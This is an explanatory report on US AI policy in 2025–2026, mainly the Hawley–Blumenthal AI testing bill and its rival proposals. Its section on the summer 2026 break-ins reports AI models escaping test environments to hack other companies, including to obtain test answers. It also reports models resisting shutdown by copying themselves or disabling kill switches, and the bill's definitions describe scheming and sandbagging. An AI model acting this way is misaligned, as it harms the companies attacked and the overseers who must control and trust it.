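The first federal appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The startup ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of the questions in them from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors add to court opinions. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld that decision.

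Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and hoped to replace Westlaw. Its system returned passages from existing court opinions and generated no new text. These facts make the case different from a suit over a chatbot trained on novels.

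Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling will reach. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argued for copyright owners on the website of the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected parties to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately in other AI cases. The ruling does not bind the California courts hearing the Anthropic and Meta suits.

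On the same facts, Thomson Reuters could not have sued under the data bill, because it is a company. The editors who wrote the headnotes perhaps could have, and they might also have had a claim against Thomson Reuters, which trained its own AI search tool on their work.

As of June 2026, the page *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) on Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site, listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to the Judiciary Committee, both on 21 July 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it becomes law first.

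## Compulsory testing at the Department of Energy

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused could not lawfully release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill has only five sections and leaves much of the detail to the energy secretary. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later regulation. According to Solender, the senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026.

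### Which AI systems the bill covers

The bill applies to "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained using more than 10^26 operations. The Romney proposals use the same threshold but add a condition about a model's purpose. The bill has no such condition, so it would cover a weather-forecasting model if its training exceeded the threshold.

Developers often keep their training figures private, but outsiders can estimate them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI development, gives the usual formula for language models:

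operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Over the threshold? |
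|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 500 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 2 trillion, of which 200 billion are active | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | No |

The model in the last row is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Epoch AI counts only those active parameters. By this estimate, a developer could build a model with twice as many parameters as the one in the first row and stay well below the threshold.

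A company with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, and few organisations have that many chips. This estimate assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50%.

The formula covers a model's main training run. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding it for good answers. The bill does not specify whether this later training counts toward the threshold. If the main run took 9 × 10^25 operations and the later stages took 2 × 10^25, the model would be over the threshold only if the department added the two. The phrase "was trained using" suggests that later training counts, but a developer close to the threshold would have reason to argue otherwise.

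The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, it projects about 10 models in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one. It counts each main training run once and leaves out variants that developers make by training the same model further. If every variant needed its own test, the department's workload could grow faster than these projections.

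Epoch AI concluded that any rule of this kind would have to cover a large number of models or have its threshold raised over time. Under the testing bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. A joint resolution goes through the same stages as a bill, including the president's signature, and Hawley and Blumenthal included no procedure to speed it up. Congress can already amend a law in this way, so the provision adds little beyond a formal channel for the secretary's advice. It does protect developers by preventing the secretary from lowering the threshold without Congress.

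### Which developers would have to take part

The bill covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including anyone who takes steps to start a training run. The definition sets no minimum revenue or number of employees and does not exempt universities or nonprofits.

The bill does not define "substantially modifies", and the phrase could cover much smaller companies than those that train these models from scratch. Some developers publish their models' weights, the parameter values that training produces, for others to download and adapt. Suppose a start-up with 20 employees took such a model, already over the threshold, and trained it further on medical records. The start-up's own training might have used a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, but it would be a covered developer if the original training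 counts as part of the new model's training.

The definition also covers foreign developers, since it has no nationality test. But it would probably not cover a US cloud company that offered a foreign developer's model unchanged, because the company would not have built or modified the model and might not own it. This matters for Chinese models with downloadable weights, because the US may be unable in practice to collect a fine from the original developer.

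The bill does not require developers to register or to notify the department when they start training, although both the 2023 framework and the Romney framework included a requirement of this kind. A company would first have to decide for itself whether it was over the threshold.

### What the department could demand

A covered developer would have two duties: to participate in the programme and to give the energy secretary, on request, the "materials and information necessary to carry out the program". The materials may include:

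- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights
- the interface or other software through which it runs
- detailed information about its training and design

The weights are the most sensitive item because anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware and software, can run the model without the developer's permission. They would also let the department run the model on its own computers, examine its internal workings and test how easily further training could remove its safeguards. Testers who can only send questions to a company's servers cannot do most of this.

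Senator Hawley's office announced in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that developers would have to submit product information to the department before deployment. But the bill's text requires a developer to provide materials only when the secretary asks. If the secretary asked for nothing, the developer could release its system without handing anything over.

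The secretary could, however, ask for information about a finished system even if the company had no plans to release it, provided the developer had built it for use in commerce. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a largely favourable analysis, noted that the bill has no disclosure requirement before training begins or before a company uses a system internally, which is correct as far as automatic disclosure goes. Whether the secretary could ask for information before training ends is less clear. The bill's definition of a developer includes someone who is starting a training run, but its definition of an advanced system refers to one that "was trained" above the threshold. A company could argue that no advanced system exists until its training passes that threshold.

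The bill also leaves a gap in how the department would handle these materials. Coyle, who writes a blog about chemical-facility security, pointed out that the bill would not stop the department from sharing what it received, on its own initiative or in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, also noted that the bill provides no new funding. The Freedom of Information Act gives companies some protection because it exempts trade secrets and properly classified information, but the bill sets no security standard for storing weights and no deadline for returning or deleting them.

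### The ban on release

No one could deploy an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce without meeting both duties. "Deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a system outside the developer's custody. Selling access through an app or publishing the weights for download would count.

As in the Romney bill, internal use would not count, so a company's engineers could use a new model to write code or do AI research, however capable it was.

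The ban could still affect companies that withheld information about an internal model, because it depends on whether the developer complies, not on whether a particular system has passed a test. Suppose a company sells access to one advanced system and keeps a stronger one for its own research. If the department asked for the stronger system's weights and the company refused, it would violate its duty to provide materials. Read literally, the bill would then bar the company from offering the first system, even if it had handed over everything about that one.

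The bill does not exempt systems already on the market. It would give the department 90 days to create the programme but sets no separate date for the ban to begin. Until the programme existed, developers would have nothing to join, so the ban could hardly have much effect.

### How large the fine would be

A developer that broke either duty or the ban would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. A developer that refused to participate or to hand over materials could owe the fine even if it had released nothing. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the fine as a penalty for failing to take part and submit the required information.

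Hawley and Blumenthal turned the Romney bill's maximum daily fine into a minimum, set no maximum and left out prison. They did not state who would impose the fine, how they would choose an amount above the minimum, or how a developer could appeal. They also left unclear how to count the days after a company publishes a model's weights, since publication happens once but others can keep using the copies indefinitely.

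A violation that lasted from the start of July to the end of September, 92 days, would bring a fine of at least $92 million. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue for those three months in 2026 was $17 billion. The minimum fine would have been about 0.5% of that, which does not support the claim in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that the fine is "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies".

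A company deciding whether to comply would compare the fine with the cost of holding back a model. If a delay reduced Anthropic's revenue by only 1%, the company would lose about $1.8 million a day, more than the minimum fine of $1 million. Only a much larger fine would change that calculation, and the bill does not guarantee one. But a week's minimum fine of $7 million could ruin the start-up that had adapted someone else's model. Large companies would have other reasons to comply, since many sell to the government and few would want to break a federal safety law openly.

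### What the tests would look for

The programme would collect data on the likelihood that a given system would cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill gives this term six meanings:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government could weaponise the system
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
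- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets
- scheming behaviour
- an attempt to bring about any of these

The list covers a much wider range of harm than the Romney bill, including the loss of human control and the effect of AI on jobs. Testers could not measure the effect on jobs by questioning a model in a laboratory. They could find out which tasks a system performs as well as a person, but whether employers then cut jobs depends on costs, laws and what else workers can do. The item that covers jobs is also ambiguous, because its "and" could mean that an incident must damage civil liberties, competition and labour markets together.

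A **loss-of-control scenario** is one in which a system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend
- subverts oversight or shutdown
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

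Some of these items cover minor errors as well as disasters. If an operator tells a chatbot to answer in 100 words and it writes 150, it has behaved contrary to its instructions. Read literally, the bill would count this as a loss-of-control scenario, and nearly every system would have one within minutes. A court might infer from the word "otherwise" in the last item that the earlier items also require serious harm, but this is not explicit in the bill. The department would need its own scale of severity to produce useful results.

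**Scheming behaviour** means that an AI system deceives its human designers or operators. The bill's two examples are hiding its true capabilities and objectives, and trying to subvert the mechanisms for overseeing it or shutting it down. A model that deliberately did badly on a test of its hacking skills would fit the first example. The definition does not mention members of the public, so a chatbot that lied to a customer would not be scheming unless the customer counted as an operator.

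The bill also defines **artificial superintelligence**, which matters for the programme's advice to Congress, as a system that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. The first is the ability to operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives. The second is the ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. The third is the potential to modify or improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control and pose substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

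The bill would apply the term superintelligence sooner than many researchers would, since they reserve it for systems far beyond the best human experts. Under the bill, a system that matches people at most tasks qualifies if it also meets the other two conditions. The third condition requires only that the system have the potential to improve itself in a way that could plausibly escape control.

As the bill stands, these broad definitions mainly determine what the department studies. They would be a serious problem for developers if they determined which models could go on sale.

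### What the programme would do

The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program would have eight tasks:

1. Offer standardised and classified testing of advanced systems.
2. Use test methods at least as strong as the attacks it expects in the real world. These would include red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system's safeguards as a skilled attacker would.
3. Arrange classified assessments by independent third parties, as well as "blind" evaluations, as far as this is feasible.
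4. Give each participant a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the department evaluated.
5. Develop recommended ways to contain dangerous systems, plan for emergencies and reduce the risks that testing reveals.
6. Use the results to inform standards, guidelines and options for regulation.
7. Help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence.
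8. Develop options for government oversight if superintelligence seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization".

For the second task, the red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors. Safety testers often use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The department would have to recruit people with this expertise, but the bill provides no new money to do so.

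The third task would only partly meet Saunders's request for third-party tests with shared results, because much of this work would be classified. The bill requires a report to the participant and a plan for Congress, but does not require the department to publish any system's results. Blumenthal said in the announcement that the programme would provide the public with information, but whether it did would depend on what the department chose to release.

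Nationalisation means that the government takes ownership of a company or its assets. The eighth task would require the department to draw up proposals, but would not give it any power to nationalise. Congress would have to pass another law before the government could use this bill's programme to take over an AI company.

The 2023 framework would have required developers to report incidents that happened after release. The bill uses the term "adverse AI incident" but has no such requirement, though the secretary could request information about these incidents if the programme needed it.

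### Whether the bill would create an approval system

Several news outlets described the bill as requiring government approval. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, referred to "testing and approval before deployment" and quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

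The bill sets no safety criteria for release, such as a minimum score or a maximum level of risk. The department would not issue a certificate or a licence, and the bill gives it no express power to prohibit a model it considers dangerous.

A hypothetical developer joins the programme and hands over everything the department requests. Testers find that its model gives reliable instructions for making a biological weapon, and their report recommends stronger safeguards. If the developer ignores the report and releases the model the next day, it has not clearly violated the bill, because it participated and provided the materials.

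The second developer has a safe model but refuses to hand over its training data, which it considers a trade secret. If the department needs the data for its tests, this developer cannot release its model. The ban would then block a safe model while allowing the first developer's dangerous one.

The bill does not clearly require testing to finish before release. The programme must "offer" tests, and developers must "participate", but the bill does not define participation or set a timetable. A developer could argue that it was participating as soon as it had joined and answered the department's requests. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that systems would be "sidelined" until a developer had shown that its product complied. But the bill requires compliance from the developer and sets no requirements for the product itself.

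Ball's description has more support if "veto" includes the power to delay. The secretary could decide that a developer was not participating until testers had finished testing its model. Officials could also keep asking for more material, and the developer could not deploy while it was failing to answer a valid request. Hawley and Blumenthal, unlike the Romney group, set no time limit for testing. A hostile or understaffed department might therefore hold up a release for months without calling the model unsafe.

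Coyle wrote that the bill would not let the department regulate developers, but that the duty to provide information and the fine for refusing would create a "de facto regulatory scheme". He expected this to grow into active regulation, partly because the bill does not forbid it.

A court might limit how far the department could expand its authority. A federal agency needs authority from Congress to restrict private conduct, and the bill authorises requests only for materials "necessary to carry out the program". The only rule the bill expressly allows the secretary to propose is a new definition of an advanced system, and that needs another law. The bill also instructs the secretary to recommend licensing requirements to Congress, which would make little sense if the department could already decide which models to license.

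The bill is therefore best understood as an evaluation mandate with some power to delay releases. The sponsors' announcement supports this reading, since Hawley promised "common-sense testing and oversight" to better inform Congress and the public, and neither senator mentioned approval. Senators can expressly give the government power to block unsafe models, as the September 2026 draft that Stan described would have done.

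### The plan for permanent oversight

Hawley and Blumenthal left the decision about approval to a later Congress. The energy secretary would have to use the programme's results to draw up a detailed plan for federal oversight of advanced AI and send it to Congress. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. In its analysis, MIRI treated licensing as an optional part of the plan, but the bill requires the secretary to address it.

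The plan would also have to cover:

- trends in the test results, including systems' ability to copy themselves, make decisions autonomously and automate AI development
- ways to monitor AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services automatically and continuously
- rules that could keep up with more efficient algorithms, which let developers build capable models with less computing power
- any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight would need
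- the chance that tested systems could escape human oversight, approach superintelligence, harm competition and jobs, undermine civil liberties or threaten humanity's existence, with options for responding to imminent dangers

Continuous monitoring of hardware could affect far more companies than the testing programme, because cloud providers and data centres serve many customers who never train an advanced model. But the secretary would only outline proposals at this stage, and Congress could reject them or do nothing.

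The bill sets these deadlines, all counted from the day it becomes law:

- **Within 90 days:** the department must set up the programme.
- **Within 360 days:** the secretary must send the first plan to Congress.
- **At least once a year after that:** the secretary must update the plan and submit it again.
- **After seven years:** the programme ends unless Congress renews it.

If the bill had become law on 1 January 2026, the programme would have had to start by 1 April and the first plan would have been due on 27 December. If the department had used the full 90 days to set up, it would have had 270 days to hire testers, obtain models, test them and write its recommendations. That is a short time to gather evidence for a permanent licensing system, especially with few models over the threshold. The yearly updates would let the secretary correct early conclusions.

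The seven-year limit applies to the programme, but the developers' duties and the ban on deployment have no end date of their own. Once the programme closed, developers would have nothing to participate in, and the secretary could no longer claim to need materials to run it. In practice, the testing requirement would lapse with the programme unless Congress renewed it or replaced it with a permanent law.

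## The dispute over the testing bill and where it stands

Groups that favour stronger AI regulation quickly backed the testing bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit advocacy group, endorsed it within a day of its introduction. ARI's president, Brad Carson, argued that if AI could surpass human intelligence, as companies predict, Congress has to get serious about oversight (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). MIRI was also enthusiastic but wanted the bill to go further.

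The bill's most powerful opponents have mostly objected to federal AI rules in general. They include President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson (Republican, Louisiana) and Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas), who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill has been in that committee since its introduction.

### The Energy Department or the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department already has AI testers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. While promoting her own AI safety bill, Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) said responsibility for AI safety should stay in that department. This would keep it "out in the open where the public can see it" and not inside the national security apparatus, she said, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Her point also applies to the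 Hawley–Blumenthal programme, which would do much of its work in secret and have no duty to publish results. Biometric Update expected both industry and civil-liberties advocates to ask why an energy agency should run the programme instead of a new independent commission.

The argument for the Energy Department is that it has supercomputers and does national security research. Some tests also require secret information. A tester has to know the correct answer to judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work, and few people outside the department's laboratories know it.

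Moving the programme to Commerce would not necessarily make it more open. Toner warned in 2024 that outsiders would find it hard to judge the institute's private tests. Congress could instead require the Energy Department to publish a summary of each assessment and keep only the dangerous details classified. The department is a much less obvious choice, though, for studying the bill's other subjects, such as labour markets and economic competition.

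### Keeping model weights safe

Coyle complained that the bill would not restrict what the department did with developers' materials. This matters most for model weights, since a thief could use them to run the model.

If six developers each face a 2% chance of theft in a given year, and the department holds copies of all six models and faces the same 2%, the chance that thieves obtain any particular model roughly doubles, to just under 4%. One break-in at the department would also expose all six models, which would otherwise take six separate thefts.

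MIRI saw the same access as one of the bill's main benefits, because it would show the government what companies had built. The department has long guarded nuclear secrets, and Saunders's account of OpenAI's security suggests that weights may not be safe with their developers either. The department would not have to keep copies, because its testers could work on a developer's premises, or use an isolated computer and delete the weights afterwards. But the bill requires none of these precautions, so the security of the weights would depend on how each energy secretary ran the programme.

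### Compute as a measure of danger

A threshold based on computing power lets a developer work out before training whether the law will apply. If the law instead covered models with dangerous abilities, someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the law required testing it. Biometric Update made a similar case for the threshold, noting that computing power is easier to observe than ability and that the two tend to rise together.

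But it also noted that better algorithms can make models more capable without a matching increase in computing power, and that some dangerous systems may fall below the threshold. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train this year would be covered, but an equally capable one trained next year with 8 × 10^25 would not. Only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

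Stan reported that Senate negotiators took the other approach in their September 2026 draft, which would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. Congress could also combine the two, using computing power to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which need further controls. That would reduce the burden on developers of harmless large models, but it would still miss dangerous small ones.

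### Open-weight models, delay and China

The bill covers models whose weights a developer publishes. These are worth testing before release because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, whereas it can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But a US law would bind American developers much more effectively than Chinese ones.

In an August 2026 letter, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models would drive customers to Chinese alternatives. Warner's office published the letter in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators' evidence included a Chinese AI lab under US trade restrictions whose share price roughly doubled after the Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models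 in June, and a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because American ones refused to help.

Neither example is much evidence about the effects of compulsory testing. A share price can rise for many reasons. The American models' refusals came from their developers' own safeguards, although the senators suspected that labs were overcorrecting in response to government pressure.

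The five senators wanted a law with public standards, and they asked the administration what notice, deadlines, appeals and confidentiality protections it offered companies. The testing bill would give all covered developers the same published duties, but it has no time limit for tests, no appeal and no confidentiality rules.

Cruz and Johnson made a broader argument about competition. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported that Cruz said "America is in an AI race with China" in autumn 2025 while promoting a rival bill. His bill, which the technology industry supported, would create a regulatory sandbox where companies can get relief from existing federal rules while they try out new products. Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead.

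The testing bill would not impose a moratorium, and Hawley called it "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). The longer the tests took, the more the bill would slow American companies. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump suggested a 30-day review before release, so even his administration has accepted some delay. Hawley and Blumenthal could answer much of the objection by writing a similar time limit into their bill.

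MIRI drew a different conclusion from foreign competition, arguing that superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built. It said the energy secretary's plan for permanent oversight should therefore also cover how the United States could verify what happens abroad, most likely through international agreements.

### Testing without the power to refuse release

As the bill stands, a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release its model anyway. MIRI acknowledged that the bill would not by itself prevent the premature development of superintelligence, but supported it as a first step that would build technical skill in government and set a precedent for imposing costs on AI developers, "even small ones". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has called for any federal law to include strong standards as well as independent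 testing.

According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford University and two colleagues wrote that testing before deployment cannot identify every risk, and Ho urged lawmakers to also require reports of harmful incidents after release, as the 2023 framework did. The power to refuse release would not address the risks that testing misses, because a model can pass every test and still cause harm in a setting that nobody tested.

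The sponsors answer that Congress needs test results before it regulates. Testing first is a reasonable way to avoid writing a bad standard into law, but the government has already blocked access to AI models without waiting for a standard.

According to the Democratic senators' letter, the Commerce Department used export-control powers on 12 June 2026 to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The department did not disclose its security concern at first, but officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the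 remaining controls on 30 June.

Even if the testing bill gave officials no power to block an AI system's release, they could still try to do so under older laws that Congress did not write for this purpose, perhaps relying on the Energy Department's test results. An express blocking power with published criteria and a right of appeal might give companies more protection than they have now.

### The bill's first year in committee

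The Senate referred the testing bill to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. Marsha Blackburn, who sits on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. In *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026), Coyle suggested that Blackburn's position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, but warned that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

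In June 2026, the bill's latest recorded action was still its referral to committee, and Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have cosponsored it, according to *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site Legisletter. On 21 July, the Senate and House had only 33 shared working days left in the year, as Duball (2026) noted in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

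### The AI agent break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and that the models broke in to get the answers to the test. The five Democratic senators wrote that the models had escaped their testing environment and that nobody had instructed them to attack another company.

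Hawley demanded answers from Altman in a letter with 16 questions, in which he called OpenAI's test and its response "reckless" (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). He also held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, where he argued for making companies liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

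Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google also confirmed one.

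These incidents strengthen the case for outside scrutiny, but the testing bill probably would not have prevented them. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the bill restricts only release outside the company. MIRI had pointed out this gap eight months before the attack.

The break-ins also showed that testing can be dangerous. The Energy Department's red teams would look for the most harmful things a model could do, so they would need to isolate it from outside networks. The bill requires the department to recommend containment methods based on its test results but sets no containment rules for the tests themselves.

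Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) responded more directly to the Hugging Face attack with a bill to require a "kill switch", a way to shut down a powerful model at short notice. The homeland security secretary would decide when to use it, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, from Lieu's office. Semafor noted as a weakness that models had, in earlier cases, tried to resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch.

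### The September letter

In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the testing bill. They argued that the break-ins had removed any remaining doubt that AI agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure", Solender reported. They added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The incidents support that claim up to a point. The companies designed these tests and were responsible for containing them, and the containment failed. An outside inspector might have noticed a live internet connection. But the public learned of several of these failures because the companies disclosed them. The incidents also provide no evidence that the Energy Department would be better at containing advanced models.

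Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally. He welcomed that and wanted "a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue.

The letter came amid unusual pressure for regulation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down, and that Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

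Republican leaders were not persuaded. Trump called the warnings a "hoax", and Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its recess, which lasted until after the November election. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, preferred a bill he was negotiating himself. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect any AI proposal to be ready for a vote. Senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably also in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. Kennedy still planned to seek unanimous consent for his own kill-switch bill, which would leave companies in control of the switch.

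### The rival routes

Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models. According to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, the order suggests that companies give the government their latest models for 30 days before release. The White House outlined the review procedures to a handful of companies in August but did not publish them. ARI, the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups asked for their release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them, according to LaCasse. A future president could revoke the order but would need Congress to repeal a law.

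Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were drafting a much stronger measure. Stan, relying on a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks, wrote that it would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a model, the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Klobuchar insisted that developers would have to work with government experts to test their models, but the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. They had not published a text or agreed on how far the government's power would extend.

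On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the testing bill, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. His bill would create an AI Safety Board that could access models for 45 days, a fixed limit that the testing bill lacks. Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

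Also on 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord's title does not refer to the kind of system that the testing bill defines. In December the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

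| Route | Is testing compulsory? | Can the government block a release? | Does state AI law survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Yes | Only if the developer fails to cooperate | Yes, unless it conflicts with the bill |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Not through the voluntary review, though officials have used export controls | Yes, since a voluntary review displaces no law |
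| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Klobuchar wanted it to be | Yes, subject to a court challenge | No, the draft would override it |
| White House Accord | No, companies agreed to hire auditors | No | Yes, since voluntary commitments displace no law |

The accord addresses only part of the senators' complaint about industry-led evaluations. Outside auditors could find problems that a company's own staff missed or kept quiet about, but the companies will hire those auditors. An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient that the energy secretary would not have.

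The Senate draft would go further than Hawley and Blumenthal in blocking unsafe models, even though two of its three authors are Republicans who had been wary of strict regulation. In return, AI companies would no longer have to follow a growing number of state laws. The testing bill offers the industry no such trade, which may help explain why it has so little Republican support.

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) proposed a similar trade in their Frontier Act. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks, and Congress would override state laws on AI development for three years. This pause could affect laws California has just passed, which require the state to designate independent organisations by January 2028 to assess frontier models and provide for a register of AI auditors by January 2029. If the Frontier Act took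 effect at the start of 2027, the pause would outlast both dates. Cantwell opposes overriding state law in exchange for a weak federal standard, and some AI safety advocates dislike the Frontier Act for the same reason.

### After the November election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Cantwell would normally be next in line to chair the Commerce Committee, and replacing Cruz as chair would remove one obstacle to compulsory testing. However, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. She might prefer to advance that proposal.

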